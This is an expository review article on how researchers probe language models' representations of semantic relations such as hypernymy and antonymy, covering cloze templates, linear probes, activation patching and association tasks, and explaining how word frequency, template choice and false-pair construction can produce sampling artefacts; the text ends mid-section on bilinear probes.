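# Probing language model representations with prompts built from semantic relations between concepts

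## Semantic relations, model representations and sampling artefacts

A semantic relation is a link in meaning between two concepts, such as that a robin is a kind of bird or that *hot* is the opposite of *cold*. Linguists and psychologists have catalogued these relations for decades, and researchers now use them to study language models, which are programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next. A researcher chooses or orders words according to a relation, gives the resulting input, called a relation prompt, to a model, and looks for the relation in the model's answer or in the numbers the model computes to produce it.

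Researchers use these prompts to learn how a model organises concepts, for instance whether it represents animals in something like a family tree. But researchers also choose the words in the prompts, and that choice alone can produce a pattern that looks like a finding about the model.

### What a model does with a prompt

Given the prompt *A robin is a kind of*, a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word here is one token, the prompt has six. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version of GPT-2), which is the token's starting point in a space with that many dimensions. The six lists then go through a stack of layers, 12 in that version of GPT-2 and 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta.

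A layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the token's running list, which is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

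where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its share but the MLP has not. The list for one token at one layer is that token's activation. After ten layers, then, the activation of *robin* is the list it started with plus twenty additions.

Some of those additions come from other words. In models that predict the next token, a head can draw on the current position and earlier ones, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. So the activation for *of* may hold a good deal of information about *robin*, but the activation for *robin* can hold none about *kind*, which comes later. One sort of head copies information from each token to the next. This causes neighbour mixing, in which a word's activation contains a trace of the word before it.

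A head in a later layer can use that trace, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) showed in small models. Suppose the prompt contained *A B* earlier and has now reached *A* again. The later head finds the position of the earlier *B*, which carries a trace of *A*, and raises the probability that *B* comes next. The two heads form an induction circuit. The circuit also works on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on their meaning.

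The model turns the last token's final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For this prompt, *bird* should ideally be among the most probable tokens.

### Which relations, and which way they point

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) covers six relations between words. The table below lists them, with *capital of* added as a factual relation.

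| Relation | Example | Same relation in reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymy (same meaning) | happy, joyful | yes |
| Antonymy (opposite of) | happy, sad | yes |
| Hypernymy (kind of, read upwards) | robin → bird | no |
| Hyponymy (kind of, read downwards) | bird → robin | no |
| Part and whole (the part is the meronym, the whole the holonym) | window → building | no |
| Capital of | Paris → France | no |

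A relation is symmetric if, whenever it holds for the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, it also holds for $(w_2, w_1)$. The other relations in the table are directed, and some measurements cannot show their direction. Cosine similarity, for example, compares two activations by the angle between them, so it gives *dog* and *animal* the same score in either order. A high score may mean that the model connects the two words, but it does not show which is the category and which is the member.

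The borders between relations are also less sharp than the table suggests. People say both that a *table* is a kind of furniture and that it is part of the furniture. Antonyms appear in similar contexts (*happy* and *sad* both go with *person*, *feeling* and *day*), so methods that rely on co-occurrence statistics, the counts of which words appear near which, have trouble telling them from synonyms. Members of a category also differ in how typical they are. In the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments, as Cao and colleagues recount them, *robin* was the best example of a bird and *penguin* the worst. A list of birds compiled from whatever comes to mind will therefore favour typical ones such as robins.

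### Three families of relation prompt

The first family consists of sentences that state a relation or prompt the model to complete one. Given *A robin is a*, the model supplies the next word and the researcher checks it. *A robin is a bird* already contains both words, so the researcher examines the model's activations instead.

The second family lists example pairs and leaves the last one incomplete, as in *hot cold, tall short, fast*. No word in the prompt names the relation, so the model has to continue the pattern from the examples, an ability researchers call few-shot learning.

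To build a prompt in the third family, the researcher places words on the nodes of a graph and moves from node to node along its edges, writing down each word. This produces a long sequence in which each word is linked to the one before it. The edges may follow real relations of meaning or join words arbitrarily. If they are arbitrary, the model could only have got the structure from the prompt.

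### From a list of words to a claim about a model

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) describes a typical experiment in detail. Diera and Scherp used WordNet, a database of relations between English words, to draw 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations (synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy and hyponymy), plus 1,000 random pairs with no relation. They kept only lower-case, purely alphabetic words of more than two letters and preserved WordNet's balance of 66% nouns, 23% verbs and 11% adjectives.

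WordNet records no hypernyms for adjectives, so parts of speech cannot be balanced within every relation, and a classifier that only detects adjectives can rule out two of the five answers. Word frequency is not among the filters, but other filters affect it indirectly. In a 2021 study that Cao and colleagues review, Hanna and Mareček discarded every category name and category member that split into several tokens. This is convenient, but it disproportionately removes rare words, which split more often than common ones.

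Diera and Scherp put each word pair into three neutral sentences, such as *The word A relates to B*, which produced 15,000 inputs. The neutral wording avoids revealing the relation, but it still puts the words in a fixed order. In these models, the second word's activation can contain information about the first word, but not the reverse.

Researchers must also choose which activations to keep. Diera and Scherp took them from every layer and averaged over all the tokens of the sentence, so *the* and *relates* count as much as *dog* and *animal*. Other researchers use a word's mean activation over its occurrences in a prompt. This mean also includes any contribution from neighbour mixing, and in a graph walk the graph determines which words are neighbours.

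The last step before claiming that a model encodes a relation is to produce a score or a picture. Diera and Scherp trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest, with no word appearing in both sets. Otherwise, the classifier could score well by remembering that *animal*, for example, was the general term in the training pairs. They report both the accuracy averaged over layers and the accuracy at the best layer, which helps because the highest of 32 noisy scores tends to overstate the model's performance. Concluding that the model encodes hypernymy because a classifier sorted these sentences is a further step, and how big a step depends on what "encodes" means.

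### Decodable, arranged, used

The claim that a model represents a semantic relation can mean at least three things. The most modest is that information about the relation can be decoded from the model's activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on words it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the property. Good performance on the training words isn't enough, because a flat boundary can almost always split forty activations in 768 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are random.

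A probe's score is hard to interpret even when it isn't inflated. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out that most words nearly always belong to the same grammatical category, so a probe for category may be recognising the word and inferring the category from it. A higher score also doesn't mean that a property plays a bigger role in the representation. In a speech model, they recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but they warn against concluding that speaker identity matters more to the representation.

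A more specific claim is that the activations have a certain arrangement, such as animals on one side and tools on the other, or months in a ring. Researchers usually look for this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They then plot the activations along the first two directions. PCA doesn't use labels, which is an advantage, but the directions of greatest variation need not reflect the property of interest, so a property can be perfectly decodable from the activations without being visible in the plot.

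Researchers also summarise an arrangement of activations with a concept vector, a direction they take to represent a concept. A common method, used in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), is to subtract the average activation for negative examples from the average for positive examples.

The third claim is that the model uses the information, and this requires intervening in a running model. Ablation removes a component or a direction. To remove direction $w$ from activation $h$, one computes

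$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

and lets the model carry on from $\tilde{h}$. If its answers get worse, the removed part mattered, provided that the operation did not take something else out along with it. If nothing happens, the conclusion is weaker than it looks. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by another path.

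Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as three runs. For example, one could run the model on *A robin is a kind of* and store all the activations, run it on *A hammer is a kind of*, then run the hammer prompt again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the robin prompt. If *bird* becomes more likely relative to *tool*, that activation carried information the model uses to answer.

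The outcome measured after an intervention matters as much as the intervention itself. Diera and Scherp also altered activations, but they measured the effect on their probe rather than on the model's next word, and they explicitly claim no causal effect on the model's predictions.

The word "representation" is ambiguous in the same way in other fields. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word into three levels: states that carry information, states whose information is useful or in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. Signals leaving the retina, for instance, carry the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder cannot extract it. These levels do not match the three claims exactly, because "usable format" is much less specific than "a ring". *A Mathematical Philosophy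 of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is stricter and reserves the word for activations that carry information, are used by the model, and can misrepresent.

### A category direction made of word frequency

A sampling artefact is a pattern in the results that comes from how someone selected or averaged the words, prompts or activations, and not from what the model represents. Suppose a researcher looks for the direction that separates animals from tools, using *dog*, *cat*, *horse* and *fish* as the animals and *awl*, *adze*, *rasp* and *spokeshave* as the tools. All the animal words are common and the tool words are rare, so the direction may partly reflect word frequency.

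As a toy model, write the activation of word $w$ as

$$x_w = a + k_w c + f_w q + e_w$$

where $a$ is the same for every word, $c$ is a category part that only animals receive ($k_w$ is 1 for animals and 0 for tools), $q$ is a frequency part that grows with the logarithm $f_w$ of the word's frequency, and $e_w$ is everything else. Subtracting the tool average from the animal average gives

$$v = c + (\bar f_{\text{animals}} - \bar f_{\text{tools}})\,q + (\bar e_{\text{animals}} - \bar e_{\text{tools}})$$

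If the animal words are a thousand times as common as the tool words, the difference in base-10 logarithms is 3, and $v$ is $c + 3q$ plus some noise. If $c$ is zero, the activations contain nothing about categories, but $v$ is roughly $3q$ and still separates animals from tools very well. Adding words from the same two lists reduces the noise but not the $3q$ term, and testing on held-out words from those lists does not reveal the problem. Testing on a rare animal and a common tool can reveal it. If $v$ classifies *ocelot* as a tool and *hammer* as an animal, it is a frequency direction.

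Real activations need not add up this neatly, but word frequency does affect them. In word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a single fixed vector, *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) reports that a vector's direction shifts gradually with frequency, independently of co-occurrence information. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found that current models have a few dimensions that take extreme values on most inputs and push the model towards predicting frequent words. The effect does not appear everywhere, though. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports a frequency direction in GPT-2's output embeddings, but in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, the activations just before the prediction step barely aligned with the corresponding direction (an average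 absolute cosine of 0.08).

This problem affects relations as much as categories, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. *Embedding Words as Distributions with a Bayesian Skip-gram Model* (2017) tested whether word embeddings could be used to identify the more general word in a pair, and compared them with the crude rule that the rarer word (*kiwi*) is a kind of the more common one (*fruit*). On one collection of pairs, neither embedding model beat the rule. On another, the rule was only 5% better than chance. Anyone who had used only the first collection could have concluded that a model represented hypernymy when it only tracked word frequency.

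How often a relation's terms occur in the training text may also affect whether a linear representation of the relation appears. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) links the two for factual relations, but leaves open whether such representations are more prevalent for common concepts or just easier to find.

Bayat Makou and colleagues deliberately produced a sampling artefact. They drew the tokens for one copying task from four frequency bands plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits (the sets of connections that seem to carry out a task) from five models. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, as if the model had specialised. Yet connections found with one band worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They call this mismatch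 phantom specialization. Their tests did detect a difference in small models trained to use two separate mechanisms, so the null result is not simply due to insensitive tests.

Neuropsychologists had a similar argument about people. Some patients name living things much worse than other objects, which suggests that the brain handles living things separately. But living things are also visually more complex, less familiar and rarer in speech, and Gale, Done and Frank (2000), in *Visual crowding and category specific deficits*, grant that a general decline could therefore look like a selective one. They add that a general decline could not explain the patients with the opposite pattern, or the cases in which the deficit remained after careful matching. Likewise, a frequency gap between two word lists is a good reason to repeat the comparison with matched words, but it does not prove that the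 model does not represent the category.

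## Prompts that ask the model to name or judge a relation

The simplest relation prompt is a sentence with a blank at the end. A researcher writes a template such as *a [W] is a kind of [V]*, puts a target word like *robin* in the first slot, and leaves the second empty. The researcher then ranks the tokens by the probability the model gives them and checks whether *bird* is first or near the top.

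This method doesn't use a probe, so there is no risk that a probe learned the relation by itself. But the researcher sees only the model's output, and a model can produce *bird* in more than one way.

### The first tests on BERT

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, had two versions of BERT predict the hidden word after phrases like *A robin is a*. The 18 nouns and nine categories came from a 1983 experiment on people's brain responses. The correct category was among BERT's top five predictions for all 18 nouns, but it ranked first for only 38.9% of them in the smaller version and 44.4% in the larger. In every other case, the top prediction repeated the noun, as in *A daisy is a daisy*.

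Ettinger then added the word *not*, as in *A robin is not a*, which makes *tree* a true completion and *bird* a false one. Both versions of BERT gave the false completion the higher probability in every such sentence. (The brain response in the 1983 experiment was not affected by *not* either.) BERT did much better on negations that people would naturally use, such as the statement that quitting smoking isn't very easy, probably because such sentences are more common in its training text. So BERT may rank *bird* first because it associates the word with *robin*, regardless of what the sentence means.

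To test how much the wording of the relation contributes, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, used a control condition that drops *is a* and puts the blank directly after *robin*. They also extended the test to 576 nouns and counted the most probable of the nine category names as BERT's answer. BERT was correct 67.5% of the time with the full sentence and 30.6% with the bare noun, so the wording does matter. But picking the category nearest to the noun in word2vec, a set of fixed word embeddings, was already correct 60.6% of the time.

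BERT did worse with the plural prompt, *robins are*, scoring 44.1% against 54.7% for word2vec. The bare noun scored 39.8%, so the relation wording added about four points here. *Robins are* may be a harder prompt for reasons unrelated to categories, since an adjective often follows it. Still, BERT gave the right answer in both singular and plural for only 36.6% of the nouns, which is hard to reconcile with a general knowledge of which things belong to which categories.

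### How the template changes the answer

*Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* (Hanna and Mareček, 2021) tried several templates on the same 863 nouns from 25 categories.

| Template | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| A [W] is a type of [V] | 16.2% |
| A [W] is a [V] | 30.3% |
| My favorite [V] is a [W] | 35.7% |
| a [V], such as a [W] | 48.3% |
| A [W] is a [V]. So is a [second member of the category] | 51.7% |

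The template that states the relation most explicitly did worst. Hanna and Mareček suggest this is because *type of* is rarer in the training text. Part of the gap also comes from BERT repeating the target word. If repetitions don't count, the first template rises to 31.4% and the second to 38.7%.

A good template can also attract answers that fit almost any word, so the template with the best score isn't necessarily the one whose answers depend most on the target word. On a different collection of 1,500 words, *few* was among the top 15 answers to the *such as* template for 438 words (as in "a few, such as Minneapolis"). With the *favorite* template, the top answer was *word* for 305 words. The *type of* template didn't have this problem, as its most common top answer came up for only 37 words.

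*RaTE* (2023), a method for checking automatically built category trees, pools templates to deal with fillers and awkward wordings. It counts a pair such as *shrimp* and *seafood* as found if the category is among the model's top answers for any template. This prevents one bad wording from ruling out a pair, but each extra template adds another chance of an accidental match. A researcher who pools templates should therefore run the same templates on unrelated pairs and count how many pass.

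Some answers counted as errors were correct but missing from the answer key. For example, BERT's answer that embezzlement is a *felony* was marked wrong because the key listed *crime*. Hanna and Mareček checked 100 of the *such as* template's errors by hand and found that 35 were correct answers. At that rate, the template's accuracy would rise from 48.3% to about 66%.

Other errors come from the format. Each blank in BERT holds one token, so the model cannot answer with a category name that splits into several. The article before the blank also affects the answer. BERT completed Ettinger's prompt *A hammer is a* with *hammer*, *tool* and *weapon*, but completed *A hammer is an* with *object*, *instrument* and *axe*.

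Better wording can raise a model's score, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the knowledge. Some researchers therefore treat the score as a lower bound on what a model knows, according to *KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024). But the score can overstate knowledge of the relation, since the results with *not* and with word2vec show that association alone can produce many right answers.

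### Six relations, forty templates and 48 people

Cao and colleagues ran the most thorough version of the test. They wrote or collected 40 templates for their six relations, from four for hyponymy to nine for antonymy, and filled them with over 1,200 nouns to make 10,507 prompts. They gave the prompts to six models, two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and Llama 3, with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. They also gave them to 48 people. Four people answered each prompt, and each could type up to five nouns.

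They used five measures:

- **Soundness** is the share of prompts for which the top answer is correct.
- **Completeness** is the share of all the correct answers that appear near the top of the list.
- **Symmetry** applies to antonyms and synonyms. A pair scores if *hot* brings up *cold* in the top five and *cold* also brings up *hot*.
- **Prototypicality** compares the model's ranking with people's. Half the score is for having the same first answer and half for a similar order.
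- **Distinguishability** asks whether words in the requested relation come before words in some other relation. For *a wall is a part of*, the list *building, house, arch, partition* is better than *building, arch, partition, house*, because an arch can be part of a wall and a partition is a related category.

For a requested relation $r$ and another relation $s$, the last measure is

$$D(r,s) = \max\big(\delta(r,s) - \delta(r,r),\ 0\big)$$

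where $\delta(r,s)$ is the average relative rank (from 0 at the top to 1) of words in relation $s$ when the prompt asks for $r$. Six relations give 30 ordered pairs. Cao and colleagues summarise them by the area under a curve, which works out to the sum of the 30 scores.

| Measure | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness, antonymy | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Soundness, other relations | 0.66 on average | around 0.30 |
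| Completeness, other relations | 0.38 to 0.50 | below 0.25 |
| Symmetry, antonymy | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Symmetry, synonymy | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Distinguishability, sum of 30 | 21.3 | 12.3 |

Prototypicality has no human score because people's answers are the standard. Most models reached about 0.40 on antonymy, and none reached 0.3 on hypernymy, synonymy or finding the whole from the part. Cao and colleagues left out the other two relations, for which people's answers showed little agreement.

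The models' confusions between relations are more informative than the averages. BERT and RoBERTa tended to rank antonyms high whichever relation the prompt named. Given *an answer is similar to*, people replied *response*, *reply* and *solution*, while five of the six models ranked *question* first. Llama did this less but had trouble distinguishing hyponyms from hypernyms and from synonyms. People also confused synonyms with words one step more general or more specific, so these relations may be hard to tell apart for people as well as models.

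The models thus did best on antonymy, but BERT and RoBERTa also confused other relations with it. Cao and colleagues suggest this may be because antonyms often appear together in phrases like *day or night*. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. In that study, a baseline of fixed word vectors beat three language models on antonymy, and the signal depended more on the specific two words than it did for other relations. A model that has learned stock pairs would do well on an antonym test even without a general notion of opposites.

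### Which problems the comparison controls

Cao and colleagues ran each prompt with both *a* and *an* and combined the probabilities, weighted by how common each article is in English. To allow for several correct answers, they built answer sets from WordNet covering every sense of the target word, with 8.9 hypernyms per word on average. They then removed any answer that stood in more than one relation to the target. The sets still have gaps. For six of the seven templates, people and all six models named *university* as the whole to which a professor belongs, but this answer counted as wrong.

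They kept only nouns that are a single token in every model's vocabulary, which makes the comparison fair but again leaves out many rare words.

The control for fillers is weaker. A filler counts as an error, so a low score may mean that the model lacked the relation or that it was just continuing the sentence. For *an answer is similar to*, the second-ranked words in the two Llama models were *in* and *but*. Even BERT-large, the best model in this respect, produced no word from any of the target's answer sets for 22.3% of prompts, against 3.8% for people. But the people were told to answer with single nouns, while the models were given only the unfinished sentence. Cao and colleagues checked word frequency and found that its correlations with the scores were mostly below 0.30. This makes it unlikely that the models succeeded only on common words, but it doesn't measure how often a filler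 ranked first.

The study also averaged scores over several templates, which hides how much the wording matters. Llama 3 8B scored 0.57 on antonymy overall but 0.86 with *the word [W] has an opposite meaning of the word [V]*, close to the human average of 0.90. On synonymy, Llama 3 70B reached 0.65 with its best template. Picking the best template after seeing the scores favors the model, though, and the human figures are averages over all the templates. The models' scores also varied by different amounts from one template to another, and for hypernymy this was true of all six models. The same test did not find sufficient evidence of this in people. The study gives quite convincing evidence that these models were more sensitive to wording than people are, but weaker evidence that they lacked the relations.

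The same doubt applies to comparisons between the two directions of a relation. The best BERT-type model beat the best Llama model in soundness by 0.10 on hyponymy and 0.12 on finding parts from wholes, despite being far smaller. Cao and colleagues connect this to the "reversal curse", the tendency of next-token models trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A". But the templates for the two directions are also worded differently (*a [W] is a kind of a [V]* for hypernymy, *my favorite [W] is a [V]* for hyponymy), so the gap can't be attributed to direction alone.

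These models are also old by now (Llama 3 dates from 2024). Newer models follow instructions, so researchers can ask them directly to judge a relation. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) gives the model two dictionary definitions and has it answer with a digit from 1 to 5, each standing for a relation. This avoids the problems of fillers, split words and ambiguous senses. But a model might fail only because it has rarely seen a term like *holonym*, so the researchers also tried a prompt that describes the relations in ordinary language.

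### Similarity judgements and free association

A researcher can also ask which words go together without naming the relation. Psychologists do this with people, whose mental representations they can't observe, and infer that two words are close in meaning if they draw similar responses. With a language model, researchers can check that inference against the activations. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

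In the forced-choice task, the model gets a cue word and 16 candidates, and picks the two most closely related to the cue. For *dog*, with candidates including *banana*, *violin*, *cat* and *leash*, a good answer is *cat, leash*. For each cue, Schiekiera and colleagues shuffled the other 4,999 words into 313 groups, so each word appeared once with every cue. In the free-association task, the model gets only the cue and produces five words. The researchers repeated this task 126 times per cue.

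Both tasks give each cue $i$ a row of counts $B_i$, with one column per response word. After reducing the weight of responses that many cues share, they computed the similarity of two cues from their rows, and compared it with the similarity of the two words' activations $e_i$ and $e_j$ at each layer $\ell$:

$$S^{\text{beh}}_{ij} = \cos(B_i, B_j), \qquad S^{\text{hid}}_{\ell,ij} = \cos(e_{\ell,i}, e_{\ell,j}), \qquad r_\ell = \mathrm{corr}\big(S^{\text{hid}}_{\ell,ij},\, S^{\text{beh}}_{ij}\big)$$

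The researchers computed the correlation over 500,000 randomly drawn word pairs. They first subtracted the average activation, since activations tend to point in a common direction that would make all words look similar. For comparison, they did the same with FastText (another set of fixed word embeddings), BERT, and the average similarities in the other seven models' activations.

| Compared with the model's activations | Mean correlation |
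|---|---|
| Other models' activations | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The model's own free associations matched its activations slightly less well than FastText did, although FastText contains no information about the model.

The 0.74 also affects how to interpret the 0.43. All these models share much of their similarity structure, so forced choice could do fairly well by reflecting what any of them has learned about English nouns. To look for something specific to the model, Schiekiera and colleagues predicted activation similarity for word pairs held out from the fitting. FastText, BERT and the other models together explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. The gain was uneven, reaching 15.9 points for Gemma 2 9B in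 one setting.

So forced choice seems to carry some information about the particular model, though not much. They suggest using it on closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see. But anyone doing so could already get the baseline from open models, and would typically have to ask roughly 1.6 million questions to gain those last two points.

### Why answers are indirect evidence, and why forced choice did better

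After layer 10, the later layers mix the information in the activation of *dog* with the instructions and the candidates, and the decoding procedure then reduces a probability distribution to a few words. Two models with different activations can therefore give the same answers. The answers also depend on whether the model follows the format. Only 85.3% of forced-choice responses obeyed the rules at first (62.3% for one model), so many final answers came from repeated prompts that restated the rules.

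Free association loses more information through sampling. A word with a 1% chance of appearing in each run will be missing from all 126 runs about 28% of the time, because $0.99^{126} \approx 0.28$. The sampling settings also cut off the least likely tokens at each step. A zero in the table of counts can therefore be a sampling artefact.

Many pairs of cues also get a similarity of zero, because a model typically produced only about 22 different words per cue, out of more than 18,000 across all cues. The rows for *robin* and *hammer* may have no responses in common, and the same may be true of *robin* and *justice*. Both pairs then get a similarity of zero, even if the activations place one pair closer together. Forced choice also measures differences between weak similarities, because it compares every cue with the same words and the model must pick two of 16 candidates even when all of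 them are unrelated to the cue.

If this explanation is right, forced choice's advantage should shrink for close neighbours, and it does. Among each word's five nearest neighbours, forced choice agreed with the activations on 20% and free association on 18%. Among the nearest 200, forced choice rose to 29%, while free association never exceeded 18%. Compressing the free-association table into fewer dimensions, which partly fills the gaps, also improved its correlation with the activations. Free association therefore has some value, but a correlation over random word pairs is close to the worst test for it because most of the pairs are unrelated.

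Forced choice has its own artefact, because whether the model picks *wolf* for *dog* can depend on whether *cat* and *leash* are in the same group, and each pair of candidates appears together only once per cue. Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how they built the candidate sets, and that they tested only common nouns.

The correlation also depends on which activations are used. Forced choice correlated at 0.35 with activations averaged over 50 ordinary sentences per word, and at 0.46 with activations from the task prompts. The task prompts probably just bring out word meaning more clearly, rather than capturing the representation behind the answers, since the correlations with FastText and with the other models rose too. Using the task prompts also moved the layer of best agreement from around 72% of the way through the model to around 30%.

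Even a perfect correlation would not show how two concepts are related. A cat is another kind of pet and a leash is something a dog wears, but the task counts both as related to *dog*.

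## Probes trained on activations from related and unrelated word pairs

To test whether activations distinguish a relation, researchers often train a probe on word pairs. For hypernymy, they might collect 1,000 true pairs such as *robin, bird* and 1,000 false ones such as *robin, carpet*, and insert each pair into the same sentence template. They then use the activations from each layer to train a separate classifier to tell true pairs from false ones.

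A classifier can do well on held-out pairs by finding some difference between the true pairs and the false ones, possibly one the researcher introduced when making up the false pairs. High accuracy at a layer therefore doesn't establish that the layer represents hypernymy.

### What the false pairs test

Suppose the true pairs always end in one of ten general nouns (*bird*, *tool*, *vegetable* and so on), while the false pairs end in words drawn at random from a list of 5,000 nouns. A classifier can ignore the first word and answer "true" whenever the second word is one of the ten. It gets every true pair right and mislabels only the false pairs that happen to end in one of the ten, about one in 500, so its accuracy is 99.9%.

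The researcher could instead make the false pairs by swapping the second words of true pairs, so that *robin, bird* and *hammer, tool* produce *robin, tool* and *hammer, bird*. Each general noun then comes second in as many false pairs as true ones, and the same classifier scores 50%. The table shows the accuracy a classifier can reach from the second word alone for four ways of making false pairs.

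| False pairs | Made from *robin, bird* | Accuracy from the second word alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random ending from the whole vocabulary | robin, carpet | about 100% |
| Ending of another true pair | robin, tool | 50% |
| Random first word from the whole vocabulary | carpet, bird | 50% |
| Reversed pair | bird, robin | about 100% |

Using random first words to make unrelated pairs can still let a probe succeed without detecting the relation. If the true pairs all begin with animals, tools or vegetables, the probe can detect those categories instead. It can also identify reversed pairs by detecting only whether the general noun comes second, without representing the direction of the relation.

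Rezaee and Camacho-Collados (2022), in *Probing Relational Knowledge in Language Models via Word Analogies*, compared different kinds of false analogy across 40 relations, including some grammatical ones. They put two pairs into a sentence such as *What Paris is to France, Rome is to Italy* and trained a classifier on the four words' activations to judge whether the analogy holds. With RoBERTa-large, the classifier was 96.1% accurate when the false analogies contained a reversed pair and 91.5% accurate when they contained two words of the same type, such as two countries. Accuracy was only 78.6% when one word came from another true pair (*Rome, Japan*). FastText's fixed word embeddings did about as well as RoBERTa on the reversed and same-type pairs (97.1% and 90.3%), so those two tests probably require little more than knowing what type of thing each word names.

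For animals and their hypernyms, accuracy was 99.9% with reversed pairs and 47.5% with replaced words. The second figure is low partly because an animal has several hypernyms, so a replacement can accidentally produce another true pair. But replaced words also gave lower accuracy on the six semantic relations without this problem, such as country and capital, averaging 68.5% compared with 95.6% for same-type pairs. Anyone who replaces words should still remove the accidental true pairs first. Reversed pairs are useless for symmetric relations such as antonymy.

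False pairs matter in both training and testing. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers on the difference between two fixed word embeddings. When every test pair belonged to one of nine known relations, the average F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.97. When they added random pairs to the test, only 13% of the pairs that the classifier accepted as wholes and parts were correct. It accepted *series, radio*, for example. Adding reversed and swapped pairs to the training data raised this precision to 95% but lowered the share of true pairs it found from 96% to 84%.

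### Lexical memorisation

A classifier that has seen many true pairs ending in *animal* may learn to accept any pair that ends in that word. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) named this lexical memorisation and measured how much of the success of earlier methods it could explain. The study used five collections of word pairs and fixed word vectors built from Wikipedia.

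Some classifiers received only the identity of the second word, with no information about its meaning. These reached an F-score of 0.96 on a collection called BLESS, and adding the word vectors did not improve it. On the other four collections, adding the vectors raised the F-score by between 0.07 and 0.16.

Diera and Scherp applied the usual remedy, a lexical split, which lets no word appear in both the training and the test pairs. This shrinks the dataset, because every pair with one word in the training set and the other in the test set must be discarded. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016), the split reduced 70,679 pairs to 28,295. It can also change the result greatly. Ravichander and colleagues trained a hypernymy probe on BERT's activations. According to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, its accuracy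 was above 90% when only the general word was new but below 60% when both words were.

A lexical split stops the classifier from memorising particular words, but the classifier can still learn what category words are like in general. In four of the five collections, Levy and colleagues' classifiers given only the second word came within 0.05 of the best classifier, even with a lexical split. Category names often occur in phrases like *animals such as* or *kinds of*, and the word vectors reflected this. Levy and colleagues then tried mismatched pairs such as *banana, animal*. Across all their set-ups, the share of mismatched pairs that a classifier accepted was about 0.935 times the share of true pairs it accepted. At that ratio, a classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would accept about 75% of the mismatched ones.

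Part of the reason is arithmetical. A linear probe on two joined vectors $x$ and $y$ computes the score

$$s(x,y) = u^\top x + v^\top y + b$$

which judges each word separately and adds up the results. It follows that

$$s(\text{robin, bird}) + s(\text{hammer, tool}) = s(\text{robin, tool}) + s(\text{hammer, bird})$$

If both true pairs score above zero, at least one of the swapped pairs must too, so the probe gets at most three of the four right. Using the difference $y - x$ doesn't help, because it is the same formula with $u = -v$. Levy and colleagues tried adding a term for the similarity between the two words. This lowered the factor from 0.935 to 0.618 but hardly improved overall performance, and they suspected that vectors for separate words might not contain the necessary information.

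When both words appear in the same sentence, the second word's activation can already contain information about the first, which a linear probe can use. But the probe's success doesn't show whether the model stores the relation with the words or computes it when they appear together.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* avoids this ambiguity by taking the two words from different sentences. It uses a bilinear probe, which gives relation $r$ the score

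$$z_r = e_w^\top W_r\, e_v$$

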